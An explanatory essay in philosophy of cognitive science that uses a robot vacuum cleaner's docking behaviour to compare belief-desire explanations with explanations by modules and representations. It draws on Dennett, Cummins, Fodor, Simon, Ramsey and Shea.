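# Explaining a robot's behaviour by its modules and representations instead of its beliefs and desires

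## Two vocabularies for one robot

An observer can explain what a robot does by saying what it believes and wants, as people do with one another. Another way is to divide the robot's control system into parts and say what information each part takes in, what it does with that information and where it sends the result. Cognitive science explains human minds in this second way, and some philosophers now hold that people with no training in cognitive science do the same with machines.

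Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns right, towards the kitchen, after its battery light comes on. Why does it turn?

### Three answers

The everyday answer is that the robot believes its battery is running low and the docking station is in the kitchen, and that it wants to recharge. Given those beliefs and that desire, turning towards the kitchen makes sense. We can also predict that the robot will now continue straight into the kitchen. This answer is useful even to an owner who knows nothing about the electronics. If they remember leaving a bin in front of the docking station, they will go and move it.

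Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes*, mental states that relate an agent to a proposition, here that the battery is low or that the station is in the kitchen. The attitude and the proposition can vary separately. For example, a cook can believe that a guest is hungry or desire that the guest be hungry. A *belief-desire explanation* explains an action by what the agent believes and wants, and *folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by such states. Other names for the practice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) include "commonsense psychology" and "belief-desire psychology".

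A physicist could answer differently. As the battery discharges, its voltage falls, which changes the state of a circuit. More current then flows to the left motor than to the right, so the left wheel turns faster and friction with the floor swings the body to the right. With enough detail, this account would cover every millimetre of the turn, but it would be enormously long and would mention the docking station only as another physical object.

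The remaining answer concerns the robot's *control system*, the hardware and software that turn its sensor readings into commands to its motors. Robots differ in how their makers divide up the work, but a chain of roughly this shape would do:

1. A battery monitor takes in a voltage reading and puts out an estimate of the charge left, say 14 per cent.
2. A task selector compares the estimate with a threshold and switches the current task from cleaning to docking.
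3. A localiser combines wheel rotations and distance readings with a stored map and puts out an estimate of where the robot is.
4. A route planner takes that position, looks up the position of the docking station on the map, and puts out a path.
5. A motion controller converts the first stretch of the path into wheel speeds. The path bends right, so the left wheel gets the higher speed.

Each item in the list is a *module*, a part of the control system defined by the job it does, with its own inputs and outputs. A module here need not be isolated from the rest of the system, though some writers reserve the word for parts that are. The localiser and the planner, for example, can share a map.

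What passes between the modules are *representations*. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and is used by the system because it stands for it. The map entry for the docking station is a good case. Suppose the owner moves the station to the hall overnight and the robot does not update its map. The entry still stands for the station's position, only now it is wrong, and the robot drives to the kitchen all the same because the planner relies on the entry. (Exact tests for modules and representations are harder to state than these examples suggest.)

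Beliefs and map entries are about something, while a voltage, taken simply as a voltage, is not. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. The term covers much more than intending, despite how it sounds. A map entry can be about a spot in the kitchen whether or not the robot intends anything.

The account by modules and the account by beliefs explain the same turn, and both involve states with content. In the account by modules, the robot turns right because the planner output a path that bends right. Someone can give the five-step chain without saying that the robot believes or wants anything, or that it does what is sensible.

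### Dennett's stances

Research on how people explain robots relies heavily on a scheme that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett asked how a person playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances, and an observer can apply all three to the same machine.

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts a machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle for a chess computer, but Dennett thought it would be pointless and require "herculean" labour. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that typing will do nothing because the machine has no power.

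An observer taking the *design stance* predicts what a thing will do from how it is designed to work, assuming that each part does its job. Dennett gives the example of an alarm clock in *True Believers* (1981; reprinted in *The Intentional Stance*, 1987). Almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. But the prediction holds only while the clock works as designed. If it is filled with liquid helium, the observer has to go back to predicting from physics.

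A design can be described in more or less detail. Depending on the level of detail, the smallest parts of the chess computer might be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. The five steps inside the vacuum cleaner look like another description of this kind, though it is disputed whether they are more than that.

The *intentional stance* is for systems that people can't practically predict even from their design. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way, so a human opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the program to make it. In 1981 he described a general method, in which the predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and then what desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose,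 and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

His working rule for beliefs was to ascribe to a system the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Under this rule, we would ascribe to a vacuum cleaner that has mapped the flat the belief that the station is in the kitchen, but no belief about who painted the kitchen.

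### What rationality does in the intentional stance

Datteri points out that the assumption of rationality has two roles here. First, it connects the robot's beliefs and desires to its behaviour. Without such a connection, a robot that wants to recharge and believes that the station is in the kitchen might do anything. Second, it helps the observer choose which beliefs to ascribe. When the robot turns right, for example, the observer assumes that this was sensible and looks for beliefs and desires that would make it so.

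That second job makes the strategy hard to refute. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knew (he must not have heard) and only later doubt that the agent is rational. If the robot turns away from the kitchen, the observer can likewise add a belief that there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room, and the turn is rational again. Taken far enough, this would let anybody explain anything. Even a lectern could count as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett raised the lectern example himself and replied that ascribing this desire gives us no predictive power we did not already have, because we knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit.

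In 1971 Dennett used "rationality" to mean only optimal design relative to a set of goals and constraints. Later he declined to define it: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." Datteri considers the lack of a definition a weakness in a tool for prediction, because two people who both adopt the intentional stance towards a robot may disagree about its most rational action and so predict different behaviour.

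He also argues that ascribing beliefs and desires does not require the assumption of rationality. An observer could use the rule that a robot turns towards room X if it wants to recharge and believes that the station is there. The observer could then predict the turn without considering it rational. This is a reason to distinguish folk psychology from the intentional stance, although philosophers sometimes use the names interchangeably. People often fail simple reasoning puzzles, and their friends still ascribe beliefs to them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether everyday folk psychology nonetheless rests on an assumption of rationality, and Stephen Stich was Dennett's best-known opponent in that debate.

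### Does the robot really believe it?

On Dennett's view, an owner need not feel foolish for saying that the vacuum cleaner believes the station is in the kitchen. He wrote in 1971 that calling something an intentional system means that ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains and predicts its behaviour, not that it really has them. One could call the ascribed states belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

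Ten years later Dennett had shifted his position, and in *True Believers* he defended what he called a milder sort of realism. On this view, any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer, because there is nothing more to being one. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. He imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss the fact that countless different finger movements would place the same order and have the same effect on the market.

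Dennett held throughout that an observer can attribute a belief to a machine without first finding it somewhere inside. Calling beliefs only useful fictions oversimplifies his view, though his 1971 paper is easy to read that way. In 1981 he separated two claims that are easily confused. He considered it beyond doubt that belief-desire descriptions capture a real pattern in behaviour. He also expected some version of the second claim, that a matching pattern of internal states produces the behaviour, to prove correct for human beings, but he did not think it obvious.

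Suppose the vacuum cleaner has no map or route planner, and when its battery runs low it steers towards an infrared beam that the docking station sends out through the kitchen door. The owner's belief-desire explanation predicts the turn as well as before, but the five-step chain is now false because it includes a map and a route planner. An explanation by modules makes claims about the inside of the machine, so an engineer can open the machine and find that they are wrong.

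### Where the module vocabulary comes from

Dennett argued that an explanation that assumes rationality leaves rationality unexplained, so anyone who wants a theory of intelligence should look inside the system, moving from the intentional stance to the design stance wherever possible. He accepted talk of internal signals and messages as a step on the way, but called it a "loan of intelligence" because a message needs a reader, and the theorist must still show how something unintelligent can do the reading.

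Classical cognitive science attempts, among other things, to explain intelligent behaviour by the modules and representations that produce it. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr explained how we see shapes by a series of stages, each turning one representation into another, from the pattern of light on the retina to a description of solid objects. Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) argued that perception and language depend on specialised, sealed-off modules. Robert Cummins, also in 1983, analysed the form of such explanations, called *functional decomposition*, in which the psychologist shows how simpler capacities, suitably organised, add up to a complicated one. Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) argued that thinking is literally computation over representations.

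All of these were scientists' and philosophers' theories about people. Silvia Larghi and Edoardo Datteri, of the University of Milano-Bicocca, applied the idea to the way laypeople explain machines. *How people understand AI*, presented at a workshop in Bremen in 2023, proposed a step "from folk psychology to folk cognitive science", and *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems* developed the proposal more fully. Larghi and Datteri argue that a person who deals with a machine forms a *mental model* of it, a set of assumptions about how it works that the person uses to explain and predict what it does. Some mental models ascribe beliefs and desires to the machine. Others ascribe modules that process representations, and a layperson who explains a machine with one of these takes what Larghi and Datteri call the *folk-cognitivist stance*.

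Larghi and Datteri give the example of a smart speaker. John asks it for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John might say that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. Or he might suppose that the speaker records his voice, turns the recording into text, and sends the text to another part that searches for the song. The fault could then be in the transcription or, if the text was correct, in the search. John needs no training in cognitive science to think like this, and Larghi and Datteri note that words such as "data" and "memory" have long been part of ordinary speech.

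That makes the proposal plausible, but John is an invented character, and Larghi and Datteri claim only that people may "at least in principle" reason as he does. They leave the question of how often people do so to experiments. *Mentalistic stances towards robots* (Larghi and Datteri, 2024), an abstract for a conference in Aarhus, draws on explanations of robot behaviour that the two had collected from children. *Le scienze cognitive del senso comune* (Larghi and Datteri, 2025), a journal article in Italian, also discusses what a folk-cognitivist is committed to believing exists.

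The earlier papers distinguished the folk-cognitivist stance from Dennett's design stance. In *Rethinking the design stance*, Larghi (2025) instead presents the folk-cognitivist stance as one of at least two versions of the design stance, the one that ascribes a mental structure to the machine.

This leaves three questions. What must be true of the robot for its modules and representations to explain the turn towards the kitchen, and not merely redescribe it? Could such explanations replace talk of what the robot believes and wants, or would something be lost? And does the folk-cognitivist stance compete with the intentional stance, or can the owner of a vacuum cleaner hold both at once?

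## How functional decomposition explains a capacity

The five steps inside the vacuum cleaner explain one turn to the right. They would also explain what the robot does on another evening, when it is in the bedroom and the docking station is in the hall, because they account for its capacity to get to the station when its battery runs low. Cummins argues in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* that psychology mostly has capacities to explain, such as seeing depth, planning or learning a language. Psychological laws are less help than one might expect, because they usually describe things people regularly do, which still need explaining. Cummins compares the tides, which people predicted from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions.

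### From a capacity to its parts

Cummins (1975) worked out the form of such explanations in *Functional Analysis*. On this account, the heart's pumping explains the body's capacity to carry food and oxygen to the tissues. Philosophers at the time mostly assumed that a thing's function explains why it is there, so that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. Cummins rejected this on the grounds that an artificial pump can also circulate the blood, so the need for circulation can't explain why there is a heart in the chest.

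Something has a capacity if it behaves in a certain way whenever certain conditions arise. Sometimes a general law can explain this behaviour without describing the thing's parts. Cummins's example is an object that rises when we let go of it under water. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes the object up with a force equal to the weight of the water the object displaces, and the object weighs less than that water.

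No law of nature covers docking. For cases like this, Cummins describes an *analytical strategy*. To explain a capacity C of a system S, one identifies less problematic capacities, C₁ to Cₙ, that belong to S or its parts, and then states how they are organised, in enough detail for someone to draw a flow chart. (Cummins calls the organisation a "program", though it need not run on a computer.) The explanation succeeds if exercising C₁ to Cₙ in that organised way amounts to exercising C.

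Docking amounts to the battery monitor, task selector, localiser, planner and motion controller performing their functions in order, so once they have done so, there is no further act of docking to explain.

Cummins illustrates the strategy with an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker or machine completes one fairly simple task, and the tasks follow one another in the right order. A list of the workers' skills would be an incomplete explanation, since the same people in the wrong order would produce scrap. John Haugeland, in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978; online 2010), counted a distinctive style of explanation, which he called *systematic explanation*, among the marks of cognitive psychology. The term is useful because it stresses that the parts have to cooperate. The robot's planner, for example, can do nothing useful until the localiser has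 supplied a position. By contrast, in a bundle of glass fibres that carries an image from one end to the other, each fibre carries one dot of light independently of its neighbours, so adding up the dots explains the image.

According to Cummins, the function of a part x in a system S is to do φ, relative to an analysis of S's capacity to do ψ, if x can do φ in S and the analysis correctly explains ψ partly by x's doing φ. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity we want to explain. A heart both pumps and thumps, and people say its function is to pump because they usually have circulation in mind. But if a psychologist explained some mental effect by the regular thumping, it would sound natural to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

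Functional decomposition explains a system's capacity by simpler capacities that belong to its parts, and explanations by modules are of this kind. Cummins's own term, *functional analysis*, is broader, because the simpler capacities need not belong to parts. When someone who has never baked makes a cake by following a recipe, the whole person does the stirring and pouring. Likewise, multiplying 27 by 32 breaks down into multiplying 2 by 7, adding 5 and 1, and so on, but as far as anyone knows no part of the brain has the job of adding 5 and 1.

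Psychologists often use "functional" in another sense. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use it for explanations by purpose, such as saying that an alarm clock beeps to wake its owner. They call explanations by parts and processes "mechanistic".

### When an analysis explains little

Nothing so far rules out silly analyses, and Cummins gives an example. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a noise characteristic of mammals. The noise can vary in tempo because the heart can beat at different rates. All of this is presumably true, but it would be odd to conclude that the heart's function is to produce a throbbing sound.

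Cummins argues that an analysis is more interesting the more the simpler capacities differ, in sophistication and in type, from the more sophisticated capacity they explain. Their organisation then has to be complex enough to account for the difference. Explaining a noise as the sum of other noises does badly by this standard, as does saying that a vacuum cleaner docks because it contains a docking module. Explaining how a computer solves logic problems in terms of storing ones and zeros does very well, because storing a one is nothing like solving a logic problem and the program has to account for the whole difference.

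The more the organisation explains, the less it matters what the parts are made of. This is why Cummins finds it plausible that a person and a machine solve a problem in substantially the same way, but not that a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in the same way. He admits that there is no sharp line between trivial and informative analyses. The analysis of the vacuum cleaner probably falls in the middle. Its planner only subtracts one position from another, which is much simpler than finding the way home, but the organisation is also simple, with just five steps in sequence.

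### One docking run in numbers

The numbers in this example run are invented. Positions are in metres east and north of one corner of the flat. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the station is a flat plate the robot can roll over, and that the robot does not check its position again after setting off.

- The battery monitor puts out 14 per cent.
- The task selector compares this with a threshold of 15 per cent and, since 14 is less than 15, switches to docking.
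- The localiser puts out a position estimate of (1, 2).
- The planner looks up the station on the map, finds (6, 2), and subtracts: (6, 2) − (1, 2) = (5, 0). It orders a drive of 5 metres east.
- The motion controller turns the wheels until the robot has covered 5 metres.

If the robot really started at (1, 2), it stops on the station. The analysis also shows what the robot would have done in other conditions. With the battery at 16 per cent, it would have gone on cleaning, and with a map entry of (6, 5), it would have driven 3 metres north as well as 5 metres east.

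If the robot's true position is instead (3, 2) and nothing else changes, the localiser still outputs (1, 2), the planner still commands a move of 5 metres east, and the robot stops at (8, 2), 2 metres past the station. The owner sees only that the robot missed, not which part caused the error.

Call the stopping point minus the true position of the station the *miss*. As long as the planner subtracts correctly, the miss is always the sum of three errors:

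miss = (stored station − true station) + (true start − estimated start) + (distance driven − distance ordered)

The map supplies the station's stored position, the localiser estimates the start, and the motion controller and wheels determine the distance driven. In this run, their contributions to the miss are (0, 0) + (2, 0) + (0, 0) = (2, 0), so the whole miss comes from the localiser.

An engineer needs the values inside the robot to do this sum, because the stopping point alone doesn't show which fault occurred. If the localiser had been right but the map had held (8, 2) for the station, the planner would again have ordered 5 metres. If the map and the localiser had both been right, the planner would have ordered 3 metres, but the robot would still have stopped at (8, 2) if its wheels had rolled 5 metres for every 3 ordered.

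These faults do lead to different results on other runs. Let there be a doorway at (9, 2), correctly marked on the map:

| Fault | From (3, 2) to the station | From the doorway to the station | From (3, 2) to the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localiser puts the robot 2 m too far west | stops 2 m east of it | stops 2 m east of it | stops 2 m east of it |
| Map puts the station 2 m too far east | stops 2 m east of it | stops 2 m east of it | stops in the doorway |
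| Wheels roll 5 m for every 3 m ordered | stops 2 m east of it | stops 2 m west of it | stops 4 m east of it |

So an owner with a tape measure and some patience could find the fault without opening the robot.

Cummins notes that designers often give each function its own part because this makes faults easier to find and repair. In a computer, functions correspond less closely to physical parts. The localiser and the planner may be two programs that share one processor, so an engineer won't find a separate localiser inside the robot and will do better to read its log.

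Cummins's 1975 definition also makes it difficult to call the localiser faulty, because a part has a function only if it can perform it. A localiser that can't find the robot's position would not have the function of finding it, so it could not fail at that function. Cummins knew that people also speak of what a part is meant to do, but he set designers' intentions aside because brains and organisms have no designers. With a robot, we can ask what the designers intended. For bodies and brains, Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that working explanations use a notion of "normal-proper" function, roughly what a part is supposed to do, which Cummins's original definition does not capture.

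### The homunculus objection

A critic might object that this account assumes what it is meant to explain. In this account, the task selector "decides" to dock and the localiser "recognises" where the robot is, but deciding and recognising are what we wanted to explain. A part that can do them looks like what philosophers call a *homunculus*, a small person inside the machine. To explain this person, we would need another one inside it, and so on without end.

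Jerry Fodor gave the standard reply in 1968. He imagined a little man in the head who ties our shoes by following a rulebook. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Fodor accepted this figure only as a "representative pro tem", standing in for a set of instructions that mention no unanalysed psychological process. In a 1975 paper reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett required that the most basic parts do nothing that takes intelligence. A theorist who meets this requirement has "discharged" the homunculi, because the explanation no longer assumes the intelligence it is meant to explain. William Lycan later described a team of homunculi who are each "more specialized and less talented" than the person they make up.

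So the regress is harmless if the parts get simpler at each level until a plain mechanism can do the task. To try this on the localiser, suppose it has two distance sensors, one pointing west and one pointing south, with walls along the west and south edges of the map. For every spot on the map, it calculates what the sensors should read there, subtracts the actual readings, squares the differences and adds them up. It then outputs the spot with the smallest total.

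At (3, 2) the west sensor should read 3 metres and the south sensor 2 metres. But somebody has left a suitcase 1 metre to the west of the robot, so the west sensor reads 1. The true position (3, 2) now scores (3 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² = 4, while (1, 2) scores (1 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² = 0, so the localiser outputs (1, 2).

"Recognising" the place now consists of subtracting, squaring, adding and picking the smallest number. Circuits made of switches can do all of that, and nobody thinks a switch recognises anything. The extra level also explains the miss better, by showing that all the arithmetic was correct and that the error arose because the suitcase was not on the map.

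An engineer can follow the analysis of a hand-written program like this one down to the lowest level, though some robots have control systems that nobody can divide up so neatly. The reply to the critic still depends largely on analysis that nobody has yet done for the brain.

### Can a part decide anything?

In 2003, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection. They argued that psychological words apply only to whole people, so it is meaningless, rather than false, to say that a region of the brain "decides". They called this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Dennett replied that theorists ascribe only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of psychological capacities to the parts.

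Figdor thinks that this reply concedes too much. Scientists and engineers often ascribe the same capacity to a whole and to its parts. A machine lifts boxes because, among other things, its engine has a camshaft that lifts valve covers, and nobody calls that explanation circular. Figdor therefore rejects the rule that parts must be stupider than wholes. She thinks we need some prior grasp of the capacity and an objective standard for ascribing it. For rotation, the equations of angular momentum provide that standard, and they apply to both ballerinas and atomic nuclei.

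For simple decisions, Figdor proposes the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. A decider accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold, then responds. The model captures the trade-off between speed and accuracy, including the extra mistakes people make when told to hurry. Researchers have since applied it to fruit flies, without knowing beforehand whether it would fit. In principle, they could test in the same way whether it fits a part of a brain.

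The vacuum cleaner's task selector would fail this test. It compares one reading with one threshold, without accumulating readings, so it can't trade speed for accuracy. A selector that added up noisy readings over several seconds might pass. Figdor accepts that even then the explanation would be incomplete until someone showed how the selector does this, which is most of what Fodor and Dennett asked for.

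When explaining robots, we can easily accommodate Bennett and Hacker's objection by writing "compares" instead of "decides". The predicted docking run stays exactly the same.

### A full explanation or a sketch?

Suppose the owner understands the five steps but doesn't know what hardware carries them out. Do they have an explanation of how the robot docks, or only an outline of one?

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that functional analyses are "sketches of mechanisms". A mechanism, in this literature, is a set of real parts whose organised activities produce the thing we want to explain. On their view, a functional analysis omits some structural aspects of the mechanism and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills these in. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychology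 is not distinct from neuroscience, since both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

Craver had already given a reason for this in 2007, when he argued that a diagram whose boxes correspond to no real components redescribes what the system does or shows how it might work. A diagram of the five steps would be of this kind for the vacuum cleaner that has no map and just follows an infrared beam.

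In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011; online 2020), Daniel Weiskopf agrees that we must distinguish how a system might work from how it does work. But he considers this a matter of evidence, and we can have evidence about capacities without knowing which physical parts have them. If we say that a child divides by copying numbers, multiplying and adding, we can test each of these abilities separately. Weiskopf also objects that the word "sketch" covers both incomplete and false accounts. An account of the robot that omits the make of the processor is merely incomplete, while one that includes a map the robot doesn't have is false. He challenged Piccinini and Craver's proposal directly in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2017; online 2020).

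An example from Cummins supports Weiskopf here. Two machines multiply equally well, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. The repeated adder takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, whereas the time the school method takes depends roughly on how many digits there are. A stopwatch can therefore tell them apart. (It isn't foolproof, as someone could build a third machine that calculates how long a repeated adder would take and waits.)

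The test runs with the tape measure work in the same way, but they too have a limit. If every entry on the map, including the doorway, is 2 metres too far east, the robot will stop in the same places as a robot whose localiser puts it 2 metres too far west. No test drive can distinguish these two faults, so the engineer has to find out which stored number is the position estimate and read it. This supports part of Piccinini and Craver's argument. Cummins would not have disagreed, since he required an analysis to end in capacities that we can explain from the make-up of the system itself. Otherwise, he wrote, we have no reason to think we have analysed the capacity as that system has it.

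How much physical detail an explanation needs may depend on the question. In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) discusses a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg reported in 1969. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number, and had to indicate whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to answer whether or not it had been. Sternberg concluded that they checked the test number against the whole list every time, since people who stopped at a match would have been quicker to say yes. This explains why the times were equal rather than different, and Rumana doubts that adding the physical parts would improve the explanation. But explaining everything that made a difference to one person's response on one occasion does require the physical parts, and for such questions Rumana sides with Piccinini and Craver, at least provisionally.

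The localiser's error is enough to explain why the robot stopped at (8, 2) and not at (6, 2). To explain everything about the drive, including how long it took and why the robot drifted a little on the carpet, we would also need to describe the motors, the wheels and the carpet.

Rumana's reservation is that functional analysis is more than a sketch of a mechanism if it explains how people get a task right and if the task is independent of the mechanism that performs it. Whether a participant's answer was correct depended on the list and on Sternberg's instructions, neither of which is part of any mechanism in the participant's head. Rumana defends only the conditional claim and expects many philosophers of science to reject the view of tasks behind it.

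Docking seems to be a task of this kind, because the 2-metre miss depends on where the station is, outside the robot. The robot has only a pair of numbers, (6, 2), which the analysis assumes stand for the station. Cummins allowed that the same internal structure might have several interpretations, each of which makes the system's capacity intelligible. Weiskopf replies that whether one of them is correct depends on what gives a representation its content.

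## What counts as a module and what counts as a representation

The analysis of the docking run also assumed that the localiser is one part of the robot. Someone else might divide the robot differently, or say that (6, 2) does not stand for the docking station but merely causes the wheels to turn for a certain time.

### Three meanings of "module"

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor used "module" for specialised systems such as those that recognise faces or work out the grammar of a spoken sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine features. Modules handle a narrow range of inputs, start automatically and usually finish within half a second. The rest of the mind can access little besides their results, which are fairly simple. They have their own neural circuits, break down in characteristic ways and develop in a characteristic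 order. Fodor cared most about the remaining feature, *informational encapsulation*, which means that a module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works.

The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system can't use the viewer's knowledge of their true lengths.

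The localiser could be encapsulated too. In the last section, it calculated the wrong position for the robot because of a suitcase that was not on the map. Suppose the robot also has a camera, and another program has correctly identified the suitcase. If the localiser has no access to that result, it will keep giving the robot's position as (1, 2).

Fodor thought that only perception, language and perhaps the control of movement worked like this. People can draw on anything they know when they form beliefs and make plans, so on his view the human mind has no planning module. The claim is controversial even for perception. People who see a single flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, which is hard to explain if vision can't use information from hearing.

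Later writers loosened the definition. Peter Carruthers, who thinks the whole mind consists of modules, allows a module to use some outside information as long as it can't use all of it. Roige Mas (2022), in *Repositioning Cognitive Kinds*, considers Carruthers's account the closest to what cognitive scientists mean by the word. It also suits a localiser whose only outside information is a map it shares with the planner.

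Robot engineers require even less of a module. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, defines modularity as dividing an agent's intelligence into "smaller, relatively autonomous units", and adds that she does not mean Fodor's full encapsulation. She recommends one module for each ability, containing the sensing, action and memory that the ability needs. A robot built this way might have a docking module and a cleaning module, each with its own way of finding the robot's position.

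The five-step chain divides the robot differently, since one localiser serves both docking and cleaning. Bryson borrows Fodor's terms for this contrast in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*. A *horizontal* division separates processes that serve every activity, such as memory, while a *vertical* division separates whole skills. Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s, which many people thought worked without representations, had a purely vertical division. Each module could sense and act, and could be wired to block or overwrite another module's signals. So two engineers can agree that a robot is modular and still disagree about what its modules are.

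Programmers use "module" for a unit of code, such as a file or a library, that they can write and replace separately. David Parnas, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), advised them to give each design decision that might later change its own module. This helps with maintenance, but the resulting units need not match the jobs the robot's parts do. The localiser might be spread over a dozen files, and one file of geometry routines might serve both the localiser and the planner. A list of files is a poor guide to how the robot finds its station, so explanations by modules use the engineers' functional sense of the word.

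### When a division is justified

The functional sense is loose enough to allow bad divisions. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon offers a way to rule some of them out. He imagines a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his table of heat flows, the figure is 100 for neighbouring cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 for neighbouring cubicles on either side of a room wall.

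Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the temperature is almost even within each room, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. An observer needs only one thermometer per room to follow this slower change between rooms.

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an "aggregate way" in the long run. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperature of the room next door, not on the temperature of each cubicle there.

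The idea carries over reasonably well from heat flows to a robot's program. Suppose the localiser checks 10,000 spots on the map against two sensor readings. It calculates 20,000 squared differences and passes a position estimate of two numbers to the planner. If other readings had led to the same estimate, the planner would have produced the same path. The motion controller can correct the wheel speeds many times before the next path arrives.

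We could instead move the boundary so that one part calculates the squared differences and the other adds them up, picks the best spot and plans the route. The program would be unchanged, but 20,000 numbers would cross the boundary instead of two. We would then have to follow the first part in detail to predict what the second will do, which is a good reason to prefer the original division. The original parts still matter to each other, though, because those two numbers decide where the robot goes.

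The more exact an approximation we want, the weaker the interactions between parts must be. Some systems, however, contain a part that interacts strongly with almost everything. Simon found one in economics, where consumption is closely linked to most industries, and he had to treat it as a special case. The robot's map is similar because the localiser and the planner both rely on it, so it seems best to count the map as a separate part.

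We also can't learn what a part is for from near-decomposability. Simon's rooms are well-separated parts, but they have no function in the building's loss or gain of heat. We still need an analysis of the kind Cummins described to identify the localiser's job. Some complex systems may not divide up like this. Simon suspected that we might fail to notice or understand those systems, because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than we are capable of.

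### Is a thermostat's metal strip a representation?

Nobody thinks that the heat passing between the rooms stands for anything, but the numbers that the localiser passes to the planner are supposed to stand for the robot's position. It is hard to say what standing for something involves beyond being caused by it.

An old-fashioned thermostat shows why it can be hard to decide what counts as a representation. It contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools below the chosen temperature, the strip touches a contact and switches the boiler on. The strip could be called a representation of the temperature, because its shape varies with the temperature and controls the heating, but it could also be called just a switch that heat operates.

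In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that theorists call too many things representations. He said they must show that a state's standing for something plays a part in how the system uses it. It is not enough that the state reliably responds to one thing and causes another, since a gun's firing pin does that when someone pulls the trigger, and nobody says the pin represents the trigger.

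The strip fails this standard because we can describe everything it does by saying that cold bends it and that bending closes the circuit. The robot's map meets the standard because the planner uses it to work out a route before the robot moves, and the route works only because the map's entries are arranged in the same way as the places in the flat. The map stands in for the flat, which is the sort of representational role Ramsey had in mind.

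Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts instead from what the system as a whole achieves. He requires a *task function*, an outcome that the system produces robustly, from a range of starting points and in varied conditions. The system must produce this outcome either because somebody designed it to or because evolution, learning or the survival of the organism has stabilised the outcome. A state inside the system is a representation if it bears a useful relation to the world and the system performs its task by processing such states in a way that makes sense given those relations.

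One useful relation is correlation. A state F of one thing carries information about a state G of another if P(G | F) ≠ P(G), that is, if learning F should change our estimate of the probability of G. Shea adds that the correlation must hold for a single underlying reason, so that a system relying on it isn't merely lucky.

Shea's own example, which closely resembles the vacuum cleaner, is a robot that moves along a line towards a charger. One internal state, *r*, correlates with the robot's distance from the start of the line, and another, *t*, is fixed at the value for the charger. The robot calculates δ = *t* − *r*, uses δ to set its speed, and stops when δ reaches zero. If *r* is accurate, the robot stops at the charger. If a fault makes *r* too low, it overshoots, as the vacuum cleaner did when its localiser was wrong. Shea thinks such explanations characteristically explain success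 by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

Success and failure need a standard, though. Shea imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles an identical robot by chance. If something then alters *t*, so that the robot goes to a different spot, nothing makes this a failure rather than a new habit. But once the robot has kept itself running for a while by recharging at the old spot, missing that spot counts as a failure.

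The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner decide from the start what counts as failure. Shea points out that the meaning of its representations therefore depends on what the designers had in mind. This makes robots unhelpful for explaining where meaning comes from in the first place, but we can still use the robot's representations to explain why it missed its station.

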